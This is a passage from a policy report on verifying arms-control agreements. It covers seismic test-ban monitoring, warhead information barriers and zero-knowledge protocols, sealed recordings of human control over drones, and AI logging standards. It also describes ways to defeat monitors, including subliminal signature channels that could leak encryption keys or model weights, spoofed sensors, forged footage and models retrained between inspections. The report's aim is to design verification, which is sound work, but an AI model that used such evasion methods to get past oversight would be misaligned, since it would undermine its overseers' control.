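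The arrangement worked, but its users disliked it. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the sites were sending signed data. Staff who understood the system thought it did its job but complained about the workload, while those who didn't understand it tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit. Crawford and Chadwick concluded that the trust rested on things the body already had, including many overlapping sensors and staff from many countries, and that the signatures had not created it by themselves.

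Their account also shows how easily a committee can overlook the subliminal channel. Many member governments were nervous about spreading encryption technology, so they preferred a signature standard whose keys could sign data but, in principle, not encrypt it. Each block of data reserved 40 bytes for the signature, and Simmons's work implies that a rigged signing device could have hidden messages in those bytes.

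### North Korea's tests and Russia's silent stations

The seismic network was designed to detect events of magnitude 4.25 and above and to locate them to within 1,000 square kilometres (US National Science Foundation, 1996). That magnitude corresponds to an explosion of roughly one kiloton, or 1,000 tons of TNT.

North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were the network's real trial, and it detected all of them. North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations, so every reading came from abroad. The first test registered at about magnitude 4.1, slightly below the design target, and many stations were not yet in place, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. The second test, in 2009, produced a clear seismic signal, but no station found xenon.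 Analysts had to pick out both tests from the thousands of shocks that, according to Sandia Lab News, pass through the Earth's crust every day.

Analysts disagree about how well this record supports the treaty. Auer and Prior (2014), in *A new era of nuclear test verification*, judged that the network had proven capable of monitoring compliance. The Heritage Foundation, which is sceptical of the treaty, values the network but considers it insufficient to verify a ban on explosions of any size. These judgements are compatible, because the network can detect a one-kiloton explosion with some confidence but may miss a test of a few tons. A state can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity.

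Such technical doubts are also easy to exploit. In a history of the US–Soviet talks on verifying two earlier test treaties, Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. Better data might not have ended that argument.

The network operates under a treaty that is not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 listed states and several have refused or delayed. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Stations still send their data to Vienna, and members receive it. The network has thus worked for decades as a very large confidence-building measure, and it may be the best evidence that states will share sensor data without a binding duty to do so.

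Supplying data is voluntary, so a state can stop. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data. The organisation noticed within days. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that supplying the data was voluntary, which was legally correct. Crawford and Chadwick point out that cutting off a station is detectable, because the expected data fail to arrive and nobody can imitate them without the signing key. The interruption did not, however, reveal what the Russian stations would have recorded.

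### Tremors and computations

The signatures authenticate the network's data only in a narrow sense, because a host could still disturb the ground around a seismometer or filter the air before it reaches a radionuclide detector. Sandia's answer is to watch each station for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. A false tremor at one station stands out if stations in neighbouring countries did not record it.

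Comparing readings from different stations works because an underground explosion shakes the ground in every direction, and the tester can't prevent this. For the same reason, the record of large tests is nearly complete, even for a country that refuses to host a station. A computation, however, can go unlogged and leave no trace in any other country. A power probe on an AI chip would be vulnerable to tampering, as a seismometer is, but there would be no neighbouring station to expose a false reading.

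The evidence is also easier to interpret for explosions than it would be for AI. Seismic waves give the place and approximate size of an explosion, and xenon can confirm that it was nuclear. Since the treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, analysts do not have to establish what the tester intended. Two states that agreed to use their flaw-finding systems only for defence would have to establish each other's intentions.

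Seismic data reveal fairly little that is secret, since they show nothing direct about a warhead's design and scientists use them to study earthquakes. A monitoring device inside a data centre would be close to much more valuable secrets, so its host would have to take the subliminal channel seriously. If the device signed one record a second and hid 200 bits in each signature, it would take more than 1,200 years to smuggle out a model whose weights fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, but only two seconds to smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key. The host could not prevent this by reading the device's messages, so it would have to keep the device away from any machine that holds such keys, or scramble the signatures on their way out.

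## Confirming a nuclear warhead without seeing its design

A seismometer records tremors that reveal little about the bomb that caused them. But an inspector has to measure the contents of a sealed container to confirm that it holds a warhead, and a good measurement would expose the design.

US–Russian treaties have largely avoided this problem by limiting deployed weapons, which each side can tally by counting the other's silos, submarines and bombers. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, says that a treaty on warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would need new methods. The host could not simply open a warhead's container, because it has its own secrets to protect and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them.

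### The information barrier

Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies show which isotopes (heavier or lighter forms of the element) are present and in what proportions. A host state may consider the exact proportions in its warheads secret. An information barrier is a system that measures these gamma rays, compares the result with a criterion both states agreed on in advance, and shows only whether the object passed.

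Suppose the agreed criterion is that at least 90 per cent of the plutonium is the isotope plutonium-239 (the figure is invented). A sealed processor reads the detector's data and turns on a green light for a container at 91 or 95 per cent, and a red light for one at 85. The inspector learns only whether the plutonium meets the criterion. A single light also leaves very little room for a subliminal channel of the kind that Simmons found in digital signatures.

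The states have to fix the criterion beforehand because an inspector who could choose a new threshold before each test could gradually narrow down the measured value. Each yes-or-no answer could halve the range of possible values, so ten answers could reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

Glaser and colleagues distinguish two ways to set the criterion for accepting an object as a warhead. Under the attribute approach, the states agree on general properties of a warhead, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. No secret object has to serve as a standard, but the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. Under the template approach, the processor compares the object's radiation with that of a warhead already accepted as genuine. This is harder to fool, provided the accepted warhead is in fact genuine.

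With either approach, both states must trust the same box. The host must make sure that the box releases no secrets, which is called certification. The inspector must make sure that the light reflects a real measurement, which is called authentication. The host usually keeps the box between inspections, so it has opportunities to tamper with it.

### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to build and test such a system. No nuclear and non-nuclear state had attempted this kind of research together before. Their first full report, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), describes a June 2009 exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway.

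Britain and Norway swapped roles to reduce the risk of leaking British weapons knowledge and to let each see the problem from the other side. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons whose inspectors watched Torland take one bomb apart. Radioactive cobalt-60 was used in place of the plutonium.

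British and Norwegian engineers had designed an information barrier together, and each country built one. Each consisted of a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from ordinary commercial parts. The unit showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light if it found none or too little. It then deleted the data. The inspectors used the system four times as the bomb passed from container to container, and the light was green each time.

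Between measurements, the inspectors had to make sure nobody swapped the contents. They sealed containers and rooms with Torland's seals, but added glitter of their own, set in glue. The glitter formed a random pattern that Torland would have struggled to copy. The inspectors photographed each pattern and later switched between the old and new photographs to spot any change. The method worked well, although some seals peeled off the painted walls and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal.

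Equipment was a harder problem. Anything Luvania brought into the secure area might have concealed a recorder, so Torland supplied all the instruments, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. This protected Torland, but Luvania had to rely on instruments that Torland had stored and operated. The exercise did not solve this problem. The players pretended that both sides had examined and approved the equipment.

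The barrier's design allows some checks for tampering. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module with a spare, and can then examine the parts for alterations. Afterwards, the inspector could check every module except the data processor, which handles the sensitive readings. This exception weakens the check because the processor also controls which light comes on.

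Both teams were highly confident afterwards that they had met their obligations. Yet the same report describes obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures, and several moments at which the host could have diverted material or staged a deception. It also states that no measurement could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The barrier detected cobalt, so a lump of cobalt in a box would have passed. Inspectors can follow an object from start to finish without knowing that it was a warhead to begin with, which the two governments called the initialisation problem.

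A later exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. This time Britain hosted, at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway sent the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received neither plans of the building nor details of how the containers were made. As a result, they could not judge whether the seals and the detector would work, or rule out that the host might "spoof" the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. Britain and Norway were friendly and both wanted the exercise to succeed, so rivals would probably find such inspections harder.

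The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reported that an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed how easily such confidence could be disrupted.

The engineers then measured real plutonium at a nuclear site in Scotland in 2012. By 2015 the barrier could confirm in a laboratory that a sample was weapons-grade. They also wrote the software twice to find out which version outsiders could check more easily. One version was in a high-level programming language, which a compiler translates into machine instructions, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to those instructions.

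Even so, the two governments described the result as a research tool. They judged that joint design helps, but that it takes elaborate and time-consuming work to authenticate equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guard it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents a later design meant to give inspectors as much confidence as possible while protecting the host's data.

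Researchers at King's College London, who studied student versions of the exercises, defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation of the other side's motives. In the 2009 exercise, hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the week went on, and the 2015 report warns that a party may mistake its trust in the other side for confidence in the process. A voluntary exchange between rivals might reasonably aim for some of both, but only confidence would last through a diplomatic quarrel.

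### A proof with marbles

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a method in *Nature* that aims to avoid recording the secret at all. It is based on an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle with a game. Suppose Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing the number. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Two totals of 100 show him that the cups matched without revealing that each held 30.

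If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could try to hide the difference by putting 70 marbles in one bucket and 60 in the other. But Bob chooses which cup goes with which bucket, so half the time he would count 90 and 110 instead of 100 both times.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles and detectors replace the buckets. The host shines a beam of neutrons through an object, and detectors behind it count the ones that get through. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the raw counts would form an image of the design. The detectors are tubes of an emulsion in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so they need no electronics that either side could rig.

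An inspection with three detectors and invented numbers would run as follows.

1. The states agree on a total of 100 bubbles per detector, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way.
2. In private, the host measures one of its warheads and finds that the beam produces 60, 30 and 80 bubbles in the three positions.
3. Still in private, the host exposes fresh detectors to the bare beam until they hold the complement: 40, 70 and 20 bubbles. It prepares one such set for a reference warhead, which the inspector already accepts as genuine, and one for the item under test.
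4. The inspector chooses which set goes behind which object.
5. The host turns on the beam, and both sides monitor its strength with their own instruments. They then count the bubbles.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded bubbles | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Added through a genuine warhead | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
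| Added through a fake with a part missing | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total for the fake** | **100** | **140** | **100** |

A genuine item gives a result of 100 everywhere. The inspector could have predicted this without any measurement, so the result contains no information about the design.

A cheating host could prepare a special set of detectors for the fake, with 40, 30 and 20 bubbles. But the inspector may put that set behind the reference warhead and the honest set behind the fake. The middle detectors would then show 60 and 140 respectively. If every mismatch is visible, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round and a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence after the fifth round as 95 per cent.

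The host must also keep the random scatter in the counts from revealing the design. Neutrons arrive irregularly, so a detector with an expected total of 100 bubbles will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100. If the host could put exactly 70 bubbles in the middle detector every time, only the 30 added by the beam would vary, and an inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out the secret number from the unusually narrow scatter. The host avoids this by using neutrons for the preload too. The preload then has a variance (a measure of scatter) of 70 and the exposure a variance of 30. The two variances add up to 100 whatever the design.

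### A test with metal cubes

The first physical demonstration used no nuclear material. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a stand-in for a warhead from two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium and hid it under an aluminium hood. They placed seven preloaded detectors behind it and added up the bubble counts from ten exposures. The expected total was 1,191 bubbles in each detector.

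When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts varied around that total about as much as chance would predict. The team also tested four fakes. The method clearly detected a pattern with its left and right sides swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would deviate as much as this fake did in about 1.3 per cent of tests, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or more repetitions.

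Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's chance of cheating undetected when it presents a batch of objects. Suppose there are ten objects, one of them the reference, and a single test misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host's best plan is to make the other nine objects fakes and prepare nine sets of detectors to match them, plus one honest set for the reference. The inspector has a one in ten chance of putting the honest set behind the reference. The host therefore escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. That may be low enough to deter a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to go undetected.

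The experiment tested one orientation of the object and one neutron energy. A real inspection would need several of each, more bubbles to reveal smaller differences, and trials with weapons materials. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a 2019 experiment in which a secret filter in the beam masks the object. An inspector can work out the combined mass and isotopes of the object and filter, but not how much each contributes. Warhead inspection was still an open research problem in 2023, when *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described the best protocol as not yet fully worked out.

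A panel of American weapons-laboratory experts had meanwhile looked for flaws in the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, pointed out that the result reveals no information only if everything goes right. If the beam fails to come on, the inspector sees 40, 70 and 20 and can subtract each from 100. A slight misalignment leaks a little information each time, which adds up over many inspections. A fake warhead also leaks information, which gives a host another reason not to cheat, but an honest host could lose secrets by mistake.

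This also makes it awkward to prove that the detectors work. The inspector would like to see them reject an object both sides know is fake, but the rejection would reveal part of the preload. The panel warned that without such a check, all the containers could be empty and used with flat preloads.

The panel suggested tipping the detectors into a box before anyone counts them, so nobody can tell which position each came from. Glaser and Goldston instead proposed recording the result on undeveloped film, which commits the host to it without revealing it, as a hash does for a digital log. After the exposure, someone photographs the detectors without developing the film, and the host checks in private that the bubbles reveal nothing sensitive. If satisfied, the host releases the detectors, and the inspector compares them with the developed photographs.

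The inspector's last-minute choice impressed the panel most. It makes cheating risky with almost any kind of detector and reduces how much the inspector has to trust the host's equipment. The panel doubted that the rest of the analogy with cryptography would hold. A zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who made the random choices, because anyone else may suspect that the two parties staged it. But states usually want to convince other governments as well.

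### The reference warhead

The comparison shows only that the objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the items a host has declared could match one another and still be the equivalent of empty containers. So the inspector needs at least one warhead that it accepts as genuine for some other reason.

The usual suggestion is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks, because a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. But a host that expected the inspection could have planted a fake on that missile. The panel proposed picking several warheads from a large missile field and comparing them with each other, since the host would then have had to plant fakes on many missiles. The inspector would then have to keep the reference under seal and have it present at every later test. The neutron method protects the design better than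 a processor in a box does, but it does not solve the UK–Norway initialisation problem.

### Baker's lessons for AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether states could verify rules on training large AI models by using mechanisms built into advanced chips. He drew on the wider history of nuclear non-proliferation treaties, US–Russian arms limits and test bans, and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

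He called for engineers to develop affordable and secure ways to check the chips without exposing their users' data and code. He also wanted states to set up an initial verification system, even one with known gaps, and give it the legal powers and precedents to close those gaps quickly once governments wanted to.

History supports starting small, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems that Baker examined grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. A voluntary exchange of AI telemetry could serve as a weak first system. Baker also noted that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, so a demand to declare data centres would have some precedent.

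Baker's evidence on reliability is weaker. The strongest verification systems have no known major failures, but they faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a successful secret violation would not appear in the record. An earlier system, which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system only afterwards. Baker also expected states to be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they gave AI security a lower priority.

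The comparison is weaker for models than for the chips that Baker studied. A warhead is a physical object that contains scarce material, so an inspector can count it, seal it and watch a state take it apart. A model is a file, so its owner can delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another elsewhere, and the weights contain no material like plutonium that a detector could find.

Matching two models is far easier than matching two warheads. The host could commit to a hash of the approved weights, and a trusted device could later compute the hash of the running copy. The inspector would learn whether the two were identical without seeing the weights. But the device would raise the same doubts as the UK–Norway box, and the hash would not show what the approved model can do. Hash matching is also stricter than the neutron test, which allows for small manufacturing differences. Any retraining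 changes the hash, whether it fixes a trivial fault or teaches the model to attack.

A match is also less reliable over time for an AI system than for a warhead. If the glitter on a sealed container is undisturbed after a year, inspectors have good reason to believe that the same warhead is inside. But an AI system's owner can retrain it between two visits, or leave the weights alone and give it new tools and instructions. The flaw-finding system could match perfectly during an inspection and be used to scan a rival's network later the same day.

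## Sealed records of human control over weapons

A drone that fires only on an operator's order can look identical to one that picks its own targets. The difference may be one software setting, so inspecting the drone, like inspecting the flaw-finding system, reveals little about how its owner will use it. Checking compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, therefore requires evidence about particular attacks.

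*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that states record every attack by a remotely controlled weapon, keep the recordings secret and give an international organisation a hash of each one. If someone later alleged that a machine had made the decision to attack, the organisation could ask for the recording and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. Gubrud and Altmann were members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other scholars.

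### Checking attacks instead of weapons

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easier to verify, because most of them have no room for people and inspectors could recognise them on sight. But around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, judged that they would not give them up any time soon.

If remote control stays legal, inspectors would have to search the software for a hidden autonomous mode. Armed forces would consider that far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards.

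Gubrud and Altmann proposed a treaty that would require a human to select each target and order each attack. A state would then have to produce evidence that a person gave a particular order, rather than prove that its drones lack a capability, which it cannot do. The only exceptions would be defences against incoming missiles and shells, which arrive too fast for a human to react. People would still have to supervise those systems, which would be barred from attacking human targets on their own.

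### What the state records and what it deposits

The recording would run from just before the operator selects the target until the order to fire. It could include:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a video of the console from the operator's side, with the operator's hands on the controls
- the commands that the console received
- codes identifying the operator and the commander responsible for the attack, who might be the same person.

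The codes might be stored in physical keys that the two must guard at all times and need in order to use the weapon.

A device at the console would store a hash of the recording and the time of the order, which Gubrud and Altmann together call a "use of force identifier". They call the device a glass box because its hardware and software would be open to everyone. A second glass box on the weapon would detect the shot, note the time and store a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console's box would send its identifier to the weapon's box over the ordinary control link. Inspectors would visit periodically to collect the contents of both boxes and check that the boxes worked.

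### An attack and a complaint

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck near a border on 3 March. The times and the shortened hashes are invented.

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:05 | The operator marks the truck on the screen | Nothing yet |
| 14:20:31 | The operator gives the order to fire | Console: the time and the hash c70e91b4 |
| 14:20:32 | The drone launches the missile | Drone: the time and the hash 5ad2083f |
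| 14:20:34 | The console's identifier reaches the drone | Drone: a copy of the console's time and hash |
| 20 April | Inspectors visit | The organisation copies everything |

In September a neighbouring government complains that the truck carried civilians and that the drone attacked them without a human order. The organisation asks for the recording and computes its hash, c70e91b4.

The inquiry can conclude that the state has not changed the recording since 20 April. The recording shows an operator studying the truck for 26 seconds and then giving an order one second before the launch. The copy on the drone indicates that the drone and console were in contact just after the shot. If the picture was sharp enough, the inquiry may also learn whether the operator could have seen civilians.

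For the seven weeks before the inspectors' visit, the state alone held the recording and every copy of the hash, so the inquiry has to rely on the security of the boxes. If the state's engineers could open them without leaving a trace, they could have replaced the recording and stored a matching hash. Altmann later suggested that the organisation could also download the hashes remotely, which would leave less time for such tampering.

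A mismatch between the recording and its hash would show that the recording had changed, but not who or what had chosen the target. If the state refused to produce the recording, the hash would show only that a recording had existed.

### A false recording, or none at all

The glass box computes a hash of whatever it receives, so a state could let software choose the target and issue the order while feeding the box old footage of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. They wanted an evidence trail that would be hard to forge.

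The early hash makes forgery harder, because a government that cheats must have the false footage ready around the time of the attack, before it knows what anyone will allege. But a government that planned to use autonomous weapons could prepare the footage in advance. The time stamps would not expose it either, since software can issue an order one second before a launch as easily as a person can.

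In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, Gubrud (2014) claimed that such a scheme should be enough to deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. Ten years later, Altmann wrote that researchers still needed to systematically study cheating and the defences against it. The later statement is the safer guide, because deterrence depends on the chance of detection, which nobody can estimate until someone has tried to defeat a working prototype.

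The proposal also relies on states to register every remotely controlled weapon, because an unregistered drone would have no glass box. Unlike a secret computation, an attack usually leaves wreckage and often witnesses, so the victim can ask for the attack's identifier. If none exists, either the attacker failed to record the attack or the weapon belonged to someone else. In a large war it would often be hard to tell which. Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025).

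### Military secrecy

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief who stole the whole database of identifiers would get no useful intelligence, only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, since nobody could guess a whole video bit by bit. But the time stamps would reveal how many attacks a state had carried out and when. An enemy already knows about many of the attacks on its own forces, but a third country might learn a good deal about the pace of a campaign.

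Opening a recording would reveal far more, including how well the drone's cameras see and how its crews choose targets. To limit this, the proposal would have the organisation request recordings only in an orderly inquiry, or possibly for a small quota of random checks. Altmann suggests it wait until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. The delay would protect operational plans, but a camera may stay in service for a decade, so a recording could still reveal what cameras still in use can do.

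The 2013 paper also proposes letting the state reveal only selected details to the inquiry. A single hash of the whole recording does not allow this, because the hash can be checked only against the complete file, and blurring even one face would change the result. The simplest remedy is to hash each part of the recording separately at the time of the attack, so that the state could later disclose the operator's commands and withhold the video.

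### Lost weapons and jammed links

If an enemy jams the control link, the operator cannot order an attack, and the proposed treaty would require the drone to hold its fire. This vulnerability to jamming is one of the strongest military reasons for wanting an autonomous mode. Jamming can also leave the evidence of a lawful attack incomplete. If the link fails just after the shot, the console's identifier never reaches the drone, and the drone's record has the same gap as if it had never been in contact with the console.

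Many drones do not come back. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station beforehand and that the station compute both hashes. The evidence survives, but nobody can compare it with a separate box on the weapon. He lists the rules for such weapons among the unsolved problems. Because so many cheap, expendable drones are in use, these weapons may well account for most of the attacks an inquiry would want to examine.

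The recording equipment seems less of an obstacle. Armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. The University of Southampton's *Student engineers achieve world-first in blockchain black box for drones* (2026) describes a civilian project in which a secure recorder kept working throughout a live flight. However, the students did not have to protect the recorder from a government that owned the drone and wanted to falsify the record.

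### The hidden autonomous mode

A state could obey the rule in every recorded attack and still keep an autonomous mode ready for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann do not claim that their hashes would reveal such a mode, but they argue that a militarily powerful system needs extensive testing in its autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide from other states' intelligence services. They say the scheme would be sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at targets of no strategic importance, but strategic weapons might need stronger measures.

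The argument from testing is weaker for simple weapons. Kallenborn points out that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. He therefore also favours checking after the fact, but with evidence that the weapon's owner does not supply:

- **Speed.** A drone that reacts faster than any human could may be acting alone.
- **Numbers.** Operators could hardly control hundreds of drones individually, especially if the drones adapt to events. Drones that merely follow a programmed route can give a similar impression.
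- **Wreckage.** A downed drone that has no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous. One without a specialised AI chip probably was not, although finding such a chip proves little.

This evidence could do for attack recordings what interception did for missile telemetry, but it is patchy. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators know their designs less well than those of commercial models. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) noted that public information does not always show how far humans took part in a given attack.

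### Approval without judgement

An accurate recording may show a person pressing a button because the computer recommended it. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly checking it is called automation bias. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that human oversight of military AI often meets the formal requirement for a human in the loop while automation bias, incentives and the opacity of the systems undermine it.

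Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this problem. They criticised a 2012 US military directive that relied on operators to "select" targets without making clear whether an operator had to mark a target on the screen or could just say "Go". Under their own, much stricter standard, the commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians, and weigh the harm to civilians against the military aim, without relying on a machine's assessment or on machine-processed data. A commander who lacks the information to do this must hold fire. The treaty might also require one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack.

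The recording can reveal some breaches of this standard. If the screen showed a grey smudge labelled "hostile vehicle", the commander cannot have identified the truck from the picture. If a console issued an order every ten seconds for an hour, its operator was probably not assessing each target. The time stamps could reveal that pattern without anyone opening a recording. But a camera cannot distinguish a tired operator from a careful one if both look at a clear picture for 26 seconds and press the same button.

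In a legal analysis, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet that duty when switching on a weapon that will find its target later. A recording of the activation would show who switched the weapon on, but not that anyone had verified the target.

### The UN talks of 2025 and 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted rules that are different from the ban Gubrud and Altmann had in mind. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others.

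The draft did not require states to keep a record of each attack or to show one to another state. It did require effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the laws of war, and an investigator would presumably need records. It also called for states to reduce automation bias as much as possible.

An earlier version came slightly closer to the subject by calling on states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), which quotes this wording, objected to its deletion. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that other participants in the January consultation also wanted it back. Even the deleted wording would have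 made a weapon's effects traceable only for the side that used it.

Governments also disagreed about what any record would have to prove. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Investigators could check a video for signs of control, but they would struggle to judge good faith from it. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

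The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report left out traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

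States would not have to wait for that instrument. Altmann suggests using sealed recordings as a confidence-building measure. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. Two states with flaw-finding systems could deposit hashes of their officers' orders, much as engineers have proposed for data-centre traffic. But an officer who approves one job may set off thousands of automated steps. The sealed order would show only what the officer authorised, so the other state would still need a log of what the system did next.

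## Standard formats for logging what an AI system does

Two states that exchange logs of their AI systems' actions can compare the logs only if both record the same events in the same way. If one state logs every network scan and the other logs only finished jobs, a hundred entries from the first may describe no more work than one entry from the second. The main existing formats serve other purposes and come from European law, an international standards committee, and software engineers who needed to monitor their own products.

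### The European duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The logs must help the provider and the deployer monitor the system, and must help identify situations in which it poses a risk or has changed substantially.

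For most systems, Article 12 does not specify what a log entry must contain. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square, has a minimum list: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the official request to Europe's standards bodies doesn't specify the contents either, because it refers them back to Article 12. Companies therefore have to make their own lists. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding compliance gaps, has a sensible list that does not appear in Article 12. It treats a system identifier, a time, an input reference, an output, an operator identifier and risk flags as mandatory.

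Under Article 19, providers must keep their logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs too, for at least six months according to the compliance website agentliability-eu.pages.dev. Financial institutions keep theirs under their sector's existing record-keeping rules. A national authority can demand access with a reasoned request, but a provider has to hand over only the logs it controls.

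These duties would probably not cover the flaw-finding system, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. They also leave a gap that would matter to a rival, since a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that anyone could have overseen the system effectively, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and model versions, and argues that many serious failures arise elsewhere, such as in how people delegate work to the system and supervise it.

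### The ISO/IEC standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing a common standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Their members voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 but was not yet finished. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication that year, but still labels the European version a final draft.

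The 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* reproduces in part, sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three groups. The flaw-finding system would create an entry when an operator submits a request, when monitoring software detects an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour, and when a person intervenes. The draft then separates the required contents of an entry from the recommended ones.

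Another chapter covers storage and access, with separate rules for the provider, the user and third parties. An inspecting state could presumably count as a third party. The chapter has no heading for how long anyone must keep the logs.

The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this may change later. A company can add a field the following week, but rival states would have to renegotiate their format, and each might suspect the other of using the revision to drop a field it found inconvenient.

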